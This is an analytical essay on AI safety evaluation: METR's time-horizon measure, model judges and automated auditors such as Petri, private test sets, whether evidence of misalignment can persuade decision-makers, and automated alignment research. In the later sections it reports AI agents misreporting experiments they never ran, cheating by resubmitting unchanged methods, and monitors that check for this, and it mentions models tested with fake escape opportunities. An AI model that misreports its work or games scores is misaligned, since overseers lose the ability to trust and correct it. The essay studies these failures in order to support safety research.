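METR's own researchers found a mistake in the fitting procedure, and fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. They also found that an agent can get a lower score by performing better. When they changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few silly failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

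Because the definition is simple, people could find these faults, say how much each one mattered and propose repairs. Nguyen and Fithian contrast the time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index is broader, but its units have no meaning outside it. Researchers have also applied the time horizon to other subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, used it to measure how much mathematics Astra could do without written reasoning.

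### Running out of long tasks

An evaluation that people understand can still stop being useful as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, because the best models could do most of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

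*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every 3.6 months. Some of the new tasks call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

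Tasks like this are closer to real research but harder for another group to repeat. A program can score a coding task identically in any laboratory, whereas different experts might like some of the designs that METR's staff rejected.

### Model judges and automated auditors

A simple program cannot check the answers to many safety questions. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, which works for a multiple-choice question but not for deciding whether a model misled someone during a long conversation. A model judge can read thousands of such conversations, and 17.1% of the benchmarks used one.

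Language models used as judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, they had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Bean's team also used a model to decide which papers were worth a closer look. Checked against human decisions on 50 papers, the model had an F1 score, which penalises both missed papers and wrongly included ones, of 84%.

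These figures come from particular judges on particular tasks. They don't show how well a new judge would recognise deception, which people may also find hard to agree on.

Automated auditors go further by using models to create tests as well as score them. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation, such as an AI agent finding evidence of fraud at the company where it works. An auditor model then plays the users and the software tools, adapting to what the tested model does. A judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or flattery. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tried 111 of these descriptions on 14 models, which would have taken people far longer by hand.

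A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor and the judge as well as on the model they test. Even a small change in the judge can matter when bad behaviour is rare. In an invented example, a model deceives someone in 20 of 1,000 conversations. One judge catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 10 honest conversations, so the reported rate is 2.8%. Its successor also catches 18 but wrongly flags 29, which raises the reported rate to 4.7%. Both judges agree with people on about 97% of the conversations or more, yet switching between them makes the same model look much worse.

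A team can measure this by saving the transcripts and having both judges score them. It can also keep a set of human-labelled transcripts and test every new judge on it. Neither is possible if the company that owns the old judge has withdrawn it and nobody kept its scores. An open-weight judge is safer in this respect because anyone can keep a copy.

Replacing the auditor is harder to correct for because a new auditor holds different conversations. Researchers can reuse the written descriptions, but a more skilful auditor may bring out behaviour that the previous one missed, so a score could rise either because the model is worse or because the test is better.

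Comparisons made at one time with the same auditor and judge are more dependable. Anthropic's finding that natural language autoencoders help an auditor discover a hidden motive comes from such a comparison, which tested the auditor with and without the tool. So an opaque instrument can be quite good for comparing two methods at one time but poor for tracking progress over several years.

The time horizon has some of these problems too. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find runs in which an agent may have cheated, though people make the final decision. When METR changed its tasks and software in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some models were no longer publicly available (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

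### Keeping the test items private

Publishing exactly how a model is scored makes it easier for developers to train for the score. *How to game the METR plot* makes this objection to the time horizon. Only 14 tasks then fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, and they covered subjects such as cybersecurity and training machine-learning models. A developer could collect practice problems on those subjects, and getting one or two more tasks right would noticeably raise its model's horizon. The essay does not accuse developers of training to improve their place on METR's chart, but they already have commercial reasons to train for the same skills, so the score may overstate how good their models are at other work.

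Published tasks can also leak into training data, even if nobody intends to cheat. METR deals with this by publishing its method and keeping most of its tasks private. Of its 228 tasks, 34 have public statements and solutions, which METR asks people not to train on. Outsiders can see what sort of work the tasks involve and check the calculation, but developers can't train on the answers to the private tasks.

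The split also provides a test for contamination, because a model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse without them. For most models, removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, removing them cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced the difference to a handful of research-engineering tasks, including one at which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never had.

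Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this type, which involve making something run faster or score higher. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. That explanation seems plausible, but it also means the data could not fully resolve the concern raised by the private tasks.

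Secrecy makes later research harder, because outsiders have to trust METR about whether the private tasks are fair. If METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, for example, that might change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and had to ask METR for the data.

The problem is much worse when the evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusual access and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they can't repeat the assessment or recalculate any part that depends on the missing evidence.

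Private questions are most useful when a developer could memorise the answers. Memorisation is less of a problem for RobustBench's public attacks, which compute new changes to the images for each model.

### Shared software

Much of the work in an evaluation is ordinary engineering, such as connecting to a model, giving it tools, restarting failed runs and recording what happened. METR wrote its own software for this, Vivaria, in 2023. For the 2026 version of the time horizon, it moved to Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK's AI Security Institute developed and many other groups use. The new horizons generally fell within the old confidence intervals, although METR had also changed the tasks.

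Inspect divides an evaluation into parts that people can replace separately. A dataset holds the test items, a solver is the model together with its prompts and tools, and a scorer marks the results. Someone who doubts a model judge can replace the scorer with a different judge or with human ratings without changing anything else. Inspect also logs each run, so another team can rescore old conversations without paying to generate them again. Petri runs on Inspect, so Anthropic didn't have to build another framework, and groups that already use Inspect can add Petri to their own tests.

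Repeating or building on an evaluation doesn't require anyone to understand how the tested model or the judge works. Researchers can run two opaque detectors on the same saved transcripts, and add a third a year later if the transcripts and labels are still available. Hollinsworth and colleagues' labelled transcripts allow this kind of reuse for probes. Other researchers can't build on an explanation of why an opaque method works, so a well-documented test may be the main way for research on it to accumulate.

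However, shared software makes a bad benchmark as easy to run as a good one. If a hundred teams run TruthfulQA with identical settings, their scores will be comparable, but most of the differences in score may still reflect general ability rather than truthfulness. Researchers have to check what the benchmark measures and repeat that check when the models change.

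## Who has to understand a method, and how much time there is

Most of the readers considered so far have been researchers, who can rerun someone's code or question a benchmark, but the people who decide whether to release a model usually can't. AI systems are also doing more of the research, and nobody knows how long researchers have before AI becomes dangerous. Each of these could change how much an understandable method is worth.

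### Evidence that outsiders will accept

Suppose researchers conclude that a model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. To get a company to stop using the model, they have to convince people who stand to lose from that decision. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince them.

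Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained a tool to report honestly what a model expects to happen. The tool reports that one action would have terrible consequences, and that these are probably not accidental. People study the action but can't see what is wrong with it, even after hearing an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that they would take drastic measures, however strong the theory and experiments behind the tool. He expects the same reaction to a deception probe that fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He thinks convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

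Studying internals can still help researchers find such behaviour. When Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, anyone could have read a transcript in which the model misbehaved, even though few outsiders could have judged the steering vector. Greenblatt warns that researchers who push hard enough might get any model to look misaligned, and that applies to this kind of work. He also sees uses that don't require persuading many people. Researchers could use a good detector to test ways of preventing misalignment, and staff who trusted it could take more precautions. A company could also sign a contract that obliges it to act if the detector fires. It would then have to judge the detector by its test results, before it had a particular model to defend.

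One reader replied that interpretability researchers should take the post as a challenge to explain their work better, so that decision-makers understand why a suspicious probe reading is alarming. That might help, since Greenblatt is predicting what will persuade people and hasn't measured it. People already act on readings they can't explain, such as blood tests, but doctors trust blood tests because they have seen what later happened to a great many patients, and probe readings have no comparable record.

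Some decision-makers are experts in another field. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of a family doctor who uses a model's prediction. The doctor needs a faithful account, in medical terms, of what happened inside the model, and a good explanation helps the doctor notice when the model is wrong. Researchers could test an explanation by planting errors and counting how many the doctors catch, and it would fail if it only made them more confident.

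Which of two methods ranks higher can therefore depend on the audience. A researcher can follow how a linear probe works more easily than how a model judge does. But the probe would give a company's board only a number, while the judge could point the board to a damning line in a transcript. If the aim is to persuade the board, its members have to understand the output, and how the method works matters much less. The probe may still be more useful to the next research team.

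### Legible problems and legible methods

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, uses "legible" differently in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so would probably not deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while it remained unsolved. A chatbot that helps terrorists on request is an example. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may deploy the system anyway. Dai gave no examples of illegible problems in the original post because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but he later published a list.

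He concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm. It removes a reason to wait, so powerful AI arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems. By the same reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that his argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. This is logically consistent, but there may be few such problems.

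Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid a good thing because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the case against making AI more capable has the same form. The commenter answered that capabilities research is different because it directly builds something dangerous, whatever other people then decide.

A more practical objection is that problems often become easier to solve as they become more legible. Once researchers can reproduce a failure in a model, they can run experiments on it, so that may be the worst time to stop working on it. Dai mentions a related argument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that aligning today's models may be a necessary step towards aligning much more capable ones, even though leaders understand today's problem better.

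Dai's argument is about problems, so it gives no reason to avoid legible methods. Leaders can easily see why a chatbot should not help build weapons, yet Anthropic's classifiers address that problem with an opaque mechanism. If solving the problem speeds up deployment, it does so whether or not anyone understands the classifiers. Researchers can also reveal a problem that leaders had overlooked, which is the work Dai values most, by using a method that outsiders can easily follow.

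His concern about false reassurance does apply here. A clear explanation of one solved problem may persuade leaders that a system is safe even though the explanation covers only the part they can see. The explanation may also be wrong, as some saliency maps were.

One commenter called legibility "a two-place word", meaning that it depends on who is reading, and Ashby similarly treated opacity as relative to the observer. Greenblatt notes that evidence from a model's internals might persuade AI systems, if they come to make the important decisions.

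### AI agents as researchers

If AI systems do most of the research, a method may not need human readers in order to accumulate improvements. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early test with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. They worked on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

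(strong model's result − weak model's result) ÷ (best possible result − weak model's result)

Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days, and the agents scored 0.97 after a further five. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, those scores would correspond to results of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents' work took 800 hours in total across the nine copies and cost about $18,000.

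People could still follow most of what the agents found. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes most of the ideas as simple and intuitive, and a few as "alien". The methods grew more complicated at first, but then their complexity stayed about the same while scores kept rising.

Building on the results was harder. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems the agents had not worked on, but only 0.47 on programming. The second-best made programming results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not got enough information from the model. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on. They could diagnose this because they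 understood what the methods relied on. The second-best method, for instance, relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for programming than for mathematics.

Agents then took on more familiar safety problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. They collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and learn from the scores, while the people could not revise their ideas. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their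 results.

Chen and colleagues also tested what helped the agents build on earlier work. Four other agents first wrote a survey of the literature, and the working agents shared results and code on a forum. Without the survey, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible safety improvement, down from 29.4%. In a separate comparison, removing the forum lowered the figure from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition had only one run, so the differences may be partly chance. If they are real, agents also benefit from a written record. The experiment can't show whether they needed explanations or only working code and scores, since the forum provided all of these.

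The results look less favourable to agents when the goal isn't fixed in advance. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), people and agents created new benchmarks, and people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. A person may add little when a score already shows which idea is better, but much more when someone has to decide what to measure.

### Extending a lens without being an expert

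The Jacobian lens is a case where combining an understandable method with an AI agent worked well. Elie, who is not an expert in interpretability, planned the experiments mentioned earlier with Anthropic's Claude Fable, the agent that ran them and suggested some of them. Elie would not have had time to do this alone, or even have thought of it.

One experiment measured how long a small change to a model's activations keeps affecting its output. In the middle layers of one model, the effect 96 tokens later was 0.56 times the effect 12 tokens later, so it seemed to level off. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, so only changes made in the first thirty or so positions could be measured 96 tokens later. With texts of 4,096 tokens, the ratio fell to 0.26 and the effect no longer leveled off. Changes in early layers still lasted longest, and changes in the final layers faded fastest.

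An explicit calculation made the distortion easier to trace, as it did with the R-lens. But Elie warns that the experiments might not make sense to a specialist, and recommends that readers ask their own AI agents to explain the figures. There is also a version of the results for agents to read. A method could spread widely in a field that works this way while few people check it closely.

### Checking what agents produce

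Agents sometimes misreport their work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have tested the effect of removing a component when their code showed they had not. Other agents can catch some of these errors. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system that examines interpretability papers along with the code and data behind them. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. But someone then has to check those agents too, and according to the talk, good tools for this do not exist yet.

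Barez and colleagues worry that errors will spread through automated pipelines. Human investigators are at least partly independent, so they tend to make different mistakes, but a single model that explains every feature repeats the same ones. If it labels 30 million features and misreads one kind that makes up 1% of them, it will produce 300,000 wrong labels that are consistent with one another. People may trust the labels because the analysis looks thorough. If developers then use the labels to improve a model, and use that model to interpret the next one, the error can reinforce itself.

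Barez and colleagues suggest testing a pipeline on features that people have already explained, as one safeguard. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show why that is difficult in practice in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They asked an agent to explain the parts of six circuits that human researchers had already analysed, and its explanations matched the published ones fairly well. But the model behind the agent had apparently memorised at least one published analysis and could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the human explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

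Errors in safety research matter most when someone combines many results into a judgement that a model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten are wrong whenever the theory is wrong, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. Agents with the same training may share many assumptions that nobody has noticed.

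Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think agents' errors will be harder to find than people's. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. An agent might also make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that someone is testing it. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in safety research the first sign of one could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

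One conclusion this evidence supports is that legible methods will lose some of their advantage. Agents can tune and combine opaque methods as long as they have the code and a reliable score, and Chen and colleagues' agents improved their scores without human direction. Some tools that people value for understanding models may not help agents. Barez and colleagues report a finding that activation oracles and similar tools gave interpretability agents no clear gain.

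The other conclusion is that legibility will matter more, because people have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues designed their system on this assumption. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. After the runs, the team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, a kind of cheating that a person can understand immediately. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to evade detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* also reports that current agents are not good enough at locating such cheating, so people can't rely on other agents to find it.

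Both conclusions can be right for different problems. An agent's method can remain opaque if people trust the test, but otherwise they have to be able to follow the agent's reasoning, or at least the evidence for its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen so that another agent can predict the rest from them. People would then have much less to read, though they would have to trust that the condensed results left out nothing important.

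Making methods legible may not lower the agents' scores much either. Their methods became more complicated during every series of runs, but among methods from the same stage, the more complicated ones did not reliably score higher. Researchers could easily test whether instructing the agents to keep methods simple lowers their scores.

### How much time there is

A method that people can understand but that starts out weaker needs time to catch up. In the earlier example of two monitors, this took three research cycles. If dangerous systems arrive after two cycles, the developer will have done the research without ever using the result. Automation could shorten each cycle, but it could also make dangerous systems arrive sooner. The invented figures below start from a cycle of eight months, with dangerous systems arriving in 16 months.

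| Assumption | Length of a cycle | Time until dangerous systems | Cycles completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 8 months | 16 months | 2 |
| Safety research four times as fast | 2 months | 16 months | 8 |
| Safety research four times as fast, AI development twice as fast | 2 months | 8 months | 4 |
| Both four times as fast | 2 months | 4 months | 2 |
| Safety research twice as fast, AI development four times as fast | 4 months | 4 months | 1 |

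The legible monitor catches up only where the table shows at least three cycles. Speeding up both kinds of work equally changes nothing, so whether long-term research pays off depends more on how many cycles fit into the time available than on whether the forecast is short or long in years.

Safety research may speed up less than AI development. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. Each test for these would take much longer, while developers trying to make AI more capable would still get quick feedback. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI becomes good at research in general only after most of the time for alignment work has passed. By then, the systems doing the research might also be more likely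 to scheme.

Automation may also speed up some safety research much more than the rest. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that automating safety research becomes central if human-level AI is close, and that progress on automated interpretability is likely because software can verify the results. The simplest forms of automation might help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Agents may therefore improve opaque detectors faster than they improve people's understanding. If the opaque monitor's miss rate in the earlier example fell by a fifth each cycle instead of a tenth, the legible monitor would need six cycles to catch up.

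Human review may also limit the pace. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods. If one person spent half an hour on each, reading them all would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. When people have to approve one round of work before the next begins, clearer methods shorten the cycle. That advantage grows as agents get faster, because reading takes up a larger share of the total time. It disappears if people let other agents do the reviewing.

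These assumptions lead to different research plans. With time for only one or two cycles, a team would do best to improve methods that already work and gather evidence that decision-makers can follow. With many cycles, it would have time to start with a weaker method that people understand. If agents make cycles very short, the team could give them the problems that have trustworthy tests and have people concentrate on designing tests and checking results.

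A funder who can't predict when dangerous systems will arrive can still ask how likely long-term research is to finish in time. Suppose it would do three times as much good as near-term research if it finished in time, and none if it didn't. It would be the better choice if the chance of finishing in time were above one in three. If late results still did half as much good as near-term research, perhaps because people could use them to contain or repair the systems, a chance above one in five would be enough.
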